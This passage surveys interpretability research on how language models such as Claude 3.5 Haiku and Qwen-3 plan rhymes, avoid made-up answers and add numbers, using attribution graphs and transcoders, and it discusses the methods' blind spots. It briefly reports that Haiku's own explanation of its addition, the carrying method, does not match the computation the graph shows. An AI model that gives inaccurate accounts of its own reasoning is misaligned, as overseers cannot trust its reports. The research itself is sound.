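Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing the planned words and rhymes at the newline and injecting others, which strongly changed the probabilities of the last word. In one experiment, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", added a "green" feature from another poem, and repeated this at each token in turn. The intervention had an effect only at the newline, the only place where the planning features are active. Steering only at the end of the line, where the model outputs the word, would have wrongly suggested that these features have no effect.

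To see whether the plan shaped the words in between, the researchers computed a second graph, for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features appear in it and promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the wording changed to suit "habit". They also let Haiku rewrite the whole line under each intervention, taking 500 samples to estimate how often each ending came up. The structure of the line changed to fit the new ending.

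They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

That line leads naturally to its last word but no longer rhymes. Whatever makes Haiku choose a rhyming word therefore seems to act at or before the line break, since nothing later in the line prevented "green", though strong steering may have overridden a later check. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature apparently represents the meaning as well as the word.

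Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the CLT may have no features for some planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan. A missing feature would leave the plan in an error node, so we can't distinguish these explanations from the graph alone. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of all the prompts they tried and describe their published cases as a biased sample, so although this couplet shows that Haiku sometimes plans, we don't know how often.

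### How did "rabbit" win?

The interventions show that Haiku holds candidates for the last word in advance, and that these candidates affect both that word and the words leading up to it. They don't show whether Haiku compared "rabbit" with "habit", or how it did so if it did.

The same rhyme features feed into both "rabbit" and "habit". Perhaps "carrot" made the difference by activating "rabbit" a bit more. That would be a very limited kind of evaluation, with two influences adding up on one candidate and only one acting on the other. Haiku might also have features that measure how well a word would fit, or the two candidates might suppress each other. Suppressing "rabbit" gave a line that suits "habit", but this is consistent with all of these possibilities, since "habit" would take over whether the most active candidate simply wins or Haiku compares the candidates carefully.

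In the multiple-choice question, attention selected an option by attending to its tokens. It can't choose between "rabbit" and "habit" that way, because the features for both are active at the same token, the newline. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the newline scales everything its OV circuit reads there by 0.6. The choice must come from how strongly each feature is active at the newline, from what the OV circuits read, or from later MLPs.

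The graph for "rabbit" might not show the candidates competing. Lindsey and colleagues say that the candidate completions have positive edges to the "say rabbit" features. If this includes "habit", the graph shows "habit" contributing to "rabbit" rather than competing with it.

A medical example in the same paper shows more of the inputs to a candidate answer. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly elevated liver enzymes, and Haiku has to name one other symptom to ask about. It answers "visual disturbances", a sign of the serious pregnancy complication preeclampsia. In the graph, pregnancy features are the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure and then the other symptoms. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, are active at the same time.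 When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in the rival condition.

Here we can see two candidates and how much each symptom contributed to the winner, but we still can't see a comparison between the candidates. In a harder example, a man has fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and Haiku outputs a question about chest pain. This question is excellent for telling heart failure from acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), and features for both conditions make it a more likely output. But Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Haiku had used the difference in how likely chest pain is in the two conditions. The features for each condition might just have made the question more likely independently.

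### One graph for each word

Each graph covers only one output token, so the couplet required two graphs. A full account of the second line, which has seven words, would take at least seven. The graphs are fairly easy to join at the newline because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The newline features therefore have the same activations in every later graph, and a reader can check where their edges lead in each.

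In the graph for "rabbit", the words in between, "like a starving", are ordinary input tokens, and nothing explains why Haiku wrote them. But the plan helped produce them, and they make "rabbit" more likely. The plan therefore affects "rabbit" both directly, through attention to the newline, and indirectly, through these words. The graph includes only the direct route.

The indirect route can matter a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan's only effect is to raise the probability of "like" from 0.2 to 0.7, and that lines with "like" end in "rabbit" 90% of the time and other lines 30% of the time.

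| | With the plan | Without the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Like", then "rabbit" | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Another word, then "rabbit" | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| **Probability of "rabbit"** | **0.72** | **0.42** |

The plan makes "rabbit" 30 percentage points more likely, but the graph for "rabbit" has no edge from the plan. Lindsey and colleagues had the model rewrite the whole line under an intervention, which captures the combined effect of both routes but doesn't separate them.

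A researcher also has to guess which words to graph. "Like" was a sensible choice in a line of seven words. But if a model wrote a thousand tokens of reasoning before its answer, there would be a thousand graphs to choose from. A search by the model could also continue from one graph to the next through the written text, which none of the graphs explains.

### A stricter definition of planning

Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for the same behavior in open models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026). They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of some token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

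- Forward planning: given an input of $n$ tokens, the representation causes the model to output $t$ at a later position $n + k$, with $k > 1$.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context in which $t$ fits.

Both conditions are about causes because predicting a model's future output from its activations isn't enough to show planning. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but it doesn't need a plan. The second condition excludes cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so "Austin" isn't shaping the words before it.

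By this definition, the "rabbit" features count as a plan because they affect both the last word and the choice of "like". The definition doesn't require the model to consider several candidates or compare them, so a model can plan without searching.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on three small tasks. In each task, a short word has to agree with a word that comes after it, so the correct choice depends on a word the model has not yet written.

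| Task | What the model has to complete | Planned word | Word before it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a/an* | "Someone who handles financial records is" | accountant | an |
| *is/are* | A sentence saying how many of 5 dogs remain after 4 leave | 1 | is |
| *el/la* | A Spanish sentence naming the sea animal with eight tentacles | pulpo (octopus) | el |

All the models usually wrote "a" where it was right. The two smallest never wrote "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and the 14B model did in over 80% of the cases that called for it. On *is/are*, the 4B model did slightly worse than chance when the answer was "is", while the 8B and 14B models got it right every time. The smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

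### What the graphs of Qwen-3 show

Hanna and Ameisen built their graphs with per-layer transcoders and froze attention, as Ameisen and colleagues had done. In the graph for the financial records prompt, the 14B model has "accountant" features active on the last word, "is". These activate "say a/an" features, which make "an" more likely. Even the models that did badly had some planning features on the English tasks, so the beginnings of the mechanism seem to appear before the ability does.

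To test these features, the researchers set them to zero on prompts where a model had succeeded and multiplied them by five on prompts where it had failed. Zeroing the features hurt performance on the "an" prompts, and amplifying them greatly improved it. Neither change had much effect on the "a" prompts, which make up about three quarters of the dataset. Since "a" is much more common in English, the models probably write it by default and need the plan only to write "an". That makes planning easy to miss, because on most of these prompts a model gives the same answer with or without it.

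Planning features such as "accountant" exert much of their influence on "an" through further features, such as "say a/an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features again while holding all the other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained, and found that the effects were much weaker. This result answers the objection that no planning is involved and the "accountant" feature raises "an" directly, just because it happens to write in a similar direction. Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but they reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models also plan.

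The same comparison can help reveal that a transcoder has missed an intermediate step, though not what that step is. In ten Chinese sentences, the model had to choose the right measure word for a noun, a bit like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". The graphs contained features for the noun but often none for the specific measure word. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the noun features of one sentence for those of another, the measure word changed to the expected one in between 20% and 52.2% of cases, generally more often in larger models. The effect was about half as large when they held the other features fixed, so some of the influence must pass through later MLPs, possibly through steps that the graph doesn't show.

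Planning mostly failed on the Spanish task. No model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because there were few of them. Some of those features represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may not be very good at Spanish.

### Couplets without backward planning

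The researchers gave each model 985 first lines written by Qwen-3 32B and had it write the second line of each couplet. The 14B model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. For up to 100 successful couplets per model, the researchers then traced the rhyming word back through a graph.

The larger models mostly used a different method from Haiku's. They began the second line with little planning. Towards its end, features for "near the end of a line" became active, and attention brought over rhyme features, such as "rhymes with -ayed", from the end of the first line. These features led to a word like "laid".

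The frozen graphs could not show why attention went back to the first line, so Hanna and Ameisen tested this separately. They used couplets that had all rhymed before the intervention. Strongly suppressing the "near the end" features reduced the rhyming rate to below 20% in all but the smallest model. They then found the five heads in each model whose attention to the first line had dropped most, and redirected only that attention. This also made the models rhyme much less often, though the drop was smaller.

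The rhyme features satisfy the forward condition. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed a couplet's rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened another couplet's, the 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, then had the steered model finish each. If the new rhyme had shaped the new line, the model should do better at finishing that line with the new rhyme. It did about equally well on both. Steering did change the wording, and in the larger models it did so more than random sampling would. But the new wording didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original wording did.

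This is a real difference from Haiku, but the test may be less sensitive than it looks, because planning for a sound takes less preparation than planning for a specific word. Many words end in "-ayed", and they fit into all sorts of lines, whereas a line that ends in "rabbit" has to be about something that could involve a rabbit.

In a small minority of couplets, the larger models also had features for a specific upcoming word, such as a "say night" feature before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the models on openings of simple children's stories. In the 14B model, only about 10% of the steered outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and had a context adapted to the word, as in "a recurring dream". They conclude that even this model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

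### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, apparently doesn't plan its rhyme ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the instruction-tuned version the carrot line, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." If the model had been writing towards "habit", suppressing the "habit" features should have changed the words before it, but it didn't. The paper's working hypothesis is that the model improvises, combining sound and topic late in the line to select the rhyme.

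A larger comparison uses probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 synthetic couplets to predict the rhyming word, and compared how well the probes did at the newline and at later positions. For the Gemma-3 models, the newline's advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The paper calls these representations "planning-compatible". That term seems about right, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

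Hanna and Ameisen show that probes can mislead. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when they replaced all the activations on that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal in less than 10% of cases. The words leading up to the animal also did little to prepare for a particular one. For example, "A small, curious" could come before "fox" or almost any other animal.

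These results suggest that planning gets more common as models grow, but the strong evidence for a plan that shapes a whole line still comes from Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen think that planning is hard to learn, so training produces it only after simpler improvements run out. During pretraining, a model also learns from text that already contains the right "an", so its own poor preparation rarely hurts its later predictions. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan.

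### Features that stay silent

"Habit" was visible because it was still active when Haiku chose "rabbit". A search could also switch its losing candidates off completely. Attribution graphs include only active features, so they would omit those candidates just as they omit words that were never part of the search. The graph would show only the winner, which would make the search look like a simple association.

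Lindsey and colleagues found suppressed features of this kind when they studied how Haiku avoids making up answers. They gave Haiku an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. Haiku apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him. In the graph for the beginning of the apology, "can't answer" features make Haiku more likely to decline. These features get input from features that are active in any conversation with a user, so Haiku seems to decline by default. "Unknown name" features also strengthen the "can't answer" features.

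When Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku said "Basketball". An ordinary graph of that answer can explain why Haiku said basketball, but not why it didn't decline, because the inactive "can't answer" features don't appear in the graph. The researchers knew about these features from the Batkin prompt, so they traced what was acting on them in the Jordan prompt and found that features for known people and known answers were suppressing them.

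The results of their interventions were mostly consistent with this. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name seemingly random sports, including chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes gave answers like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, and other effects required very strong steering. They conclude that the circuit they found is only part of the mechanism.

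The circuit also helps explain a mistake Haiku made. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the name was familiar. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer. To explain why Haiku answered wrongly, they had to know which features should have been active but weren't.

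They could find the silent features only because they knew roughly what to compare. Nearly all of the CLT's features are inactive on any given token. A second prompt narrows these down to the ones that are active only in that prompt, but somebody has to choose it. Changing a known name to an unknown one was an obvious choice for a study of made-up answers. Finding a rejected rhyme in the same way would require a prompt on which the model uses that word, and somebody would have to suspect which word it was before they could write the prompt.

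Ameisen and colleagues suggest a method that needs less guesswork, which is to remove each active feature in turn and see which inactive features become active. This should find a candidate that a single feature is suppressing. If two features are each strong enough to suppress it, removing either one alone won't activate it. Trying all pairs takes much more computation, since 500 active features require only 500 single removals but form 124,750 pairs.

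### What pruning removes

Pruning can remove even active candidates before anyone reads the graph. It ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output and keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share of that influence, by default 80%. A second step prunes the remaining edges similarly, keeping 98% of their influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. Hanna and Ameisen used the same thresholds to display their Qwen-3 graphs.

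Ameisen and colleagues varied the share of node influence they kept to get the acronym graphs described earlier, all from one prompt:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17 and makes the graph much easier to read. Removing another 28 nodes lowers completeness by a further 0.12. The right balance depends on the prompt and on what the reader is looking for. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand.

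Pruning is a reasonable way to find the main causes of an output, but it is biased against losing candidates. Suppose the influence on "rabbit" were distributed like this (again with invented numbers):

| Node | Influence on the output | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Say rabbit" | 40% | 40% |
| "Rabbit" on the newline | 25% | 65% |
| Rhyme feature | 15% | 80% |
| "Habit" on the newline | 8% | 88% |
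| Other features | 12% | 100% |

At the default threshold, pruning removes "habit" from the graph, which then seems to contain only one candidate. At 90%, "habit" stays. If the model's selection of "rabbit" had left "habit" with no effect on the output, the influence of "habit" would be zero and no threshold below 100% would keep it. So the more completely a search eliminates the effect of rejected candidates, the less likely they are to remain in the pruned graph.

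Pruning can also remove a computation that the model spreads across many features. A single feature that did a comparison and had 20% of the influence would probably survive, but if 50 features shared the comparison and had 0.4% each, pruning could remove all of them, even though their combined influence would be the same.

A reader can lower the risk by starting the graph somewhere other than the output. For the Jordan prompt, Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the "can't answer" features, which showed what suppressed them. Someone studying the couplet could trace back from "habit" on the newline, and pruning would then keep whatever matters most to "habit". Hanna and Ameisen point out that a graph can start from any direction in the model's activations, so one could also start from the difference between "rabbit" and "habit" to find what separates them. Both approaches only work for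 candidates the reader has already found.

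## Two-digit addition: from one prompt's graph to a general procedure

Addition is a fair test of whether graphs that each describe how a model handled one input can be combined into an algorithm that works on many, because every addition problem has one right answer and people know several methods for finding it.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes *calc: 36+59=* with 95. The graph has two main parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that computes its exact last digit. On the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to "the sum is near 92". On the second, features for a final 6 and a final 9 lead to "the sum ends in 5". Late features combine the two results to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. A third path, of medium precision, helps narrow the estimate. Both main paths pass through lookup-table features, which fire on a particular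 pair of inputs, such as a final 6 with a final 9, and promote the matching property of the sum.

They then suppressed some of these features in Haiku itself. Without the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened, the estimate stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

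When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that longer prompt contained the same parallel paths as before, so Haiku's explanation doesn't match the graph.

### All 10,000 problems

Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture in a graph usually becomes clear within one to two hours. At that rate, reading a graph for every problem from 0+0 to 99+99 would take at least 10,000 hours. Ameisen and colleagues instead ran all 10,000 problems and recorded how active each feature was on the "=" token. They drew each feature's results as an operand plot, a 100 by 100 grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other.

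The patterns are easy to read. A feature for "the sum is near 92" makes a diagonal band, because pairs with about the same sum lie along a diagonal. A feature for "the second number ends in 9" makes ten evenly spaced stripes. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" makes a regular grid of isolated points.

Within this domain, the plot describes a feature completely. Researchers normally have to infer what a feature means from samples of text, and Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they did this for the addition features. For example, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow it in the samples. The plots distinguish the two, since a feature for any sum ending in 5 would also fire on 7 + 8.

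### Virtual weights and interference

To get from a set of features to a procedure, a researcher also needs connections that hold on every prompt. The edges of an attribution graph change with the prompt, but the virtual weight between two features at the same token position is fixed. This weight is the inner product of the source feature's summed decoder vectors and the target feature's encoder vector, and it covers only information that stays in the residual stream. Together, these weights would give a wiring diagram of the replacement model that doesn't depend on the prompt.

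Most of the connections in the diagram are interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost any two of them have some weight between them. If two features never activate together, the weight between them can be large without ever affecting an output. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

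Keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems avoided most of the interference. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for particular operands feed lookup-table features, which feed features for properties of the sum, which feed the answer. For instance, "say a number ending in 5" features receive input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. These connections generalize the graph for 36+59 to problems that nobody traced individually.

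### Correcting the weights with co-activation

Most domains have no complete list of inputs. For these, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source feature is when the target is active. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. For a source $i$ and a target $j$,

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij},$$

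where $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. With invented numbers:

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Source activation when the target is active | TWERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Related to the target | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
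| Unrelated, never active with the target | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly active almost everywhere | 0.03 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Switches the target off completely | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes the unrelated feature, as intended. For the "say a game name" feature, it made many more of the top connections interpretable. But it also moves the third feature, whose virtual weight is tiny, to the top of the list. Ameisen and colleagues found many real connections like this, where the co-activation statistics determined the ranking.

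The last row is a bigger problem for anyone trying to find search in a model. A feature that reliably prevents another from activating is never active together with it, so the correction removes the connection that explains why the second feature is inactive. If a winning candidate switches off its rivals, TWERA will treat the links between them as interference.

TWERA also covers only connections within one token position. One could include attention by computing a separate weight for every head, but those weights would help only if one also knew where each head attends and when, and they would still miss information that passes through several heads in turn. This limitation matters less for addition because the plotted features are all on the "=" token. The global weights would omit most of a procedure that kept moving partial results between tokens.

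Outside addition, Ameisen and colleagues mostly found global connections rather difficult to understand, though they had some success with refusals, where they could see many specific kinds of harm feeding into general "harmful request" features. Addition was unusual because they could list every input, which made the features precise and removed most of the interference. Nobody can list every trip a model might plan. It would be possible to list every input for a small puzzle, but a transcoder could also memorize a puzzle that small, which makes depth collapse more likely.

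### The same step under different features

Even without global weights, a reader can sometimes recognise a procedure by seeing the same features in many graphs. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 plus 9" feature from the addition graph also fires in tables of astronomical measurements. In one table, an observation started at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45.

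The "6 plus 9" feature also fires in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. In the graph for such a citation, five features from the simple addition graphs work together with features for the journal's founding date. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku reuses the same addition features on very different content.

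Often, though, the features change with the context. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature fired on only some. The features of larger CLTs were less general than those of smaller ones. This is feature splitting, in which a dictionary represents one concept as several narrower ones. A related problem is absorption, in which specific features take over some of the cases a general feature would otherwise cover. The general feature might then respond to all U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles.

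Suppose a model compares two candidates the same way on every topic, but the transcoder has split this step into 20 features, and each prompt activates 4 of them at random. Two prompts would then have no comparison feature in common about 38% of the time. To a reader, a search procedure that the model applies to travel plans, recipes and chess moves might look like a different circuit each time. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues describe the generalisation they find as only a lower bound.

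Pruning makes the overlap look even smaller. In another of their experiments, Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they studied in the groups that these circuits share, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing the pruned graphs would therefore have missed half of the shared features, even though the prompts were translations of each other. Research groups also prune at different thresholds. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps edges that account for 95% of the influence, compared with 98% in the original method.

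### Attempts to match graphs

Researchers usually handle splitting by merging similar features by hand into one larger node, called a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues say this is labor-intensive and probably loses information. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) automate the merging for Gemma-2-2B. They run a graph's features on four or five additional prompts with related content and group the features by how they respond.

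Checking a feature on additional prompts can correct a misleading first impression. For example, one feature promotes the word "capital". On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it peaked on "is" and looked like a detector for that word, but on the additional prompts it fired on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital".

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing those for one answer and strengthening the corresponding groups for another, without freezing attention. The answer changed as intended in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps between U.S. states. In three other domains, the rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. Random sets with the same number of features in each layer succeeded in at most 7.6% of cases. The rates for the groups and the random sets both count the best of several combinations and strengths, so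 the gap between them is more informative than the rates themselves.

This is solid evidence that the groups matter, but most are named after words like "Texas" or "capital". The "Texas" and "California" groups correspond because the researchers specified in advance that each fills the role of the state. Finding the same comparison in a travel plan and a recipe would require matching features by what they do, since the two texts would share almost no words.

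*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a similar weakness. It uses a language model to label and group features, and shows how this could help to scan for interesting graphs without choosing a behavior first. But the grouping ignores a feature's layer, token position and connections, which would identify a step by its role. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

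A more direct test is circuit patching, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* defines as transplanting part of one circuit into another with a similar structure and checking whether the behavior transfers. If a comparison step from one task worked in another, that would be good evidence of a shared procedure. But the paper intervenes in the replacement model, so a successful transplant there would still need to be checked in the original model.

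One can also build a single circuit for a whole task instead of comparing graphs afterwards, but this also involves a trade-off between readability and coverage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted with this approach had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the circuit alone matches the model's performance.

### A known mechanism, traced from one prompt

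Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested how well one prompt's graph recovers a procedure that researchers already partly understood. GPT-2 Small continues *The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17* with a two-digit year, which should be later than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that together promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the strongest edges to the top ten outputs. It then measured what these features did for about 100 starting years. Using the CLT, Goodfire found relevant features, including several that promote large numbers, without the hand-designed experiments of the earlier study.

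The features form a less clear picture than the neurons. One feature contributes only for starting years from 06 to 14, and another only for 11. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it might favor 62 after 90. Another does the opposite of the task and promotes small numbers. Yet another promotes even years after odd ones, and in ordinary text it fires before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons".

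Some of the narrowness comes from how Goodfire selected the features. It used a prompt with the year 11, which favors features specialised for years near 11, and it acknowledges that pooling several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Anyone who reads only one graph has the same problem. A graph for 1764 could contain quite different features, and the reader would have to work out that both graphs show a comparison of years.

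### Heuristics or a procedure?

Ameisen and colleagues conclude that, as seen through the CLT, Haiku adds with "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. Either Haiku has no general procedure for addition, or it has one that the CLT breaks up into heuristics.

Independent work supports the first reading. Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons without any transcoder, so CLT training can't have produced their finding. They also found a "bag of heuristics", in which some neurons respond to properties of the operands and others to properties of the result. The interventions also support the first reading, because the estimate mostly survived when the last-digit path failed.

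But neurons and CLT features share a restriction that favors tables. Each adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold. Suppose a feature that reads the two operands directly fires on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. Its total before the threshold is some amount for the first number plus some amount for the second:

$$[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].$$

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. The feature therefore also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't represent "the sum is 5". That requires an intermediate step, which lookup-table features provide. These features appear partly because of how both networks are built, so their presence isn't strong evidence against a more general rule.

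Kantamneni and Tegmark describe such a rule in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied how models represent numbers and found a few directions that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. Keeping only these directions preserved much of the models' performance. The results fit a "Clock" algorithm, which treats remainders as positions on a dial, so one rule for adding angles can replace a table of 100 pairs of digits. For remainders after division by 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

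Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, since one describes the representations and the other the steps. They also say that the CLT's features are not guaranteed to be the simplest way to divide the computation, and that some of the less important periodic features may be artifacts. The Fourier account, however, leaves out features that matter in the graphs, such as those for numbers beginning with 95.

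There is fairly good evidence that Haiku doesn't use the school method of carrying, but much weaker evidence that it has no general procedure. A short program could estimate the sum, find its last digit and take the number nearest the estimate that ends in that digit. This works for any two numbers, as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. Haiku may do something close to this, though the answer of 91 suggests that it doesn't follow the procedure exactly. Goodfire's result adds to the suspicion that CLTs make procedures look more like tables, since the features in that work were narrower than the neurons in the same model. A search could likewise appear as a collection of narrow preferences that each look like a heuristic.

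### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on roughly one in four prompts, and even on those they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Failing to find search is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't search. If someone thought a model was 50% likely to search on some prompt, and a graph would reveal the search in a quarter of such cases, finding nothing should lower the estimate only to about 43%.

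Prompt length has no fixed limit, but graphs grow quickly with it. Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 10-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes and a 1,000-token prompt has about 235,000. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Ameisen and colleagues handle longer prompts by tracing only the most influential nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* caps its graphs at 7,500 feature nodes, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

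By late 2026, researchers had also taken the method beyond language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for image generators. The models with published graphs include the following:

| Model | Replacement used | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model | CLT | Ameisen and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small | CLT | Goodfire |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CLT | Draye and colleagues |
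| Gemma-2-2B | CLT | Birardi and Paulo |
| Gemma-3-4B-it, with images | Per-layer transcoders | *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* |
| Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Per-layer transcoders | *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Transcoders and sparse attention | OpenMOSS |
| FLUX.1 and SD3.5-medium (image generators) | Transcoders | *DifFRACT* |

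Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, is the only closed commercial model in the table. The largest open language model in the table has 14 billion parameters. If search becomes common only in more capable models, these graphs may mostly come from models that rarely search.

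## Graph search and chess: known search algorithms seen through such a graph

Researchers have used methods other than transcoders to find search, or something close to it, in a few networks. We already know a good deal about how these networks work, so we can ask how much of it an attribution graph would show.

### A transformer that finds paths

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through directed acyclic graphs, which are sets of numbered vertices joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Given a graph, a start and a goal, the model has to name the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. Simple proofs have the same form. If Alice is a mammal, mammals are warm-blooded, and warm-blooded animals can shiver, then the next step in proving that Alice can shiver is to conclude that she is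 warm-blooded.

How far the model has to look ahead depends partly on how long the wrong branches are. If the goal is eight steps away but every other branch from the start ends after two, the model only has to look two steps ahead to rule them out. Most random maps require looking one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced training set, in which short and long lookahead distances were equally common. They trained a six-layer model with one attention head per layer on 883 million examples, with maps of up to 41 vertices. It was nearly perfect on new maps, including random ones.

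### Recovering the algorithm

To find out how the model does this, they changed its attention weights one input at a time, starting in the last layer at the position that outputs the answer. They set each weight there to zero, and in separate runs to a large value, and marked it as important if the logit of the model's answer fell by more than a threshold. They tried large values because some heads conveyed information by attending to every token except one. They then did the same in the earlier layers, marking a weight as important if changing it affected either the answer or an important weight in the last layer.

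To explain each important attention weight, they next replaced one vertex number in the input with a number that wasn't on the map, or removed one token's position information, and measured how much the match between query and key changed. A large change means that information about that vertex or position had reached one of the two tokens and that the head was using it. They held attention fixed in the layers below, much as an attribution graph does, but recomputed the query-key match, which an attribution graph leaves out.

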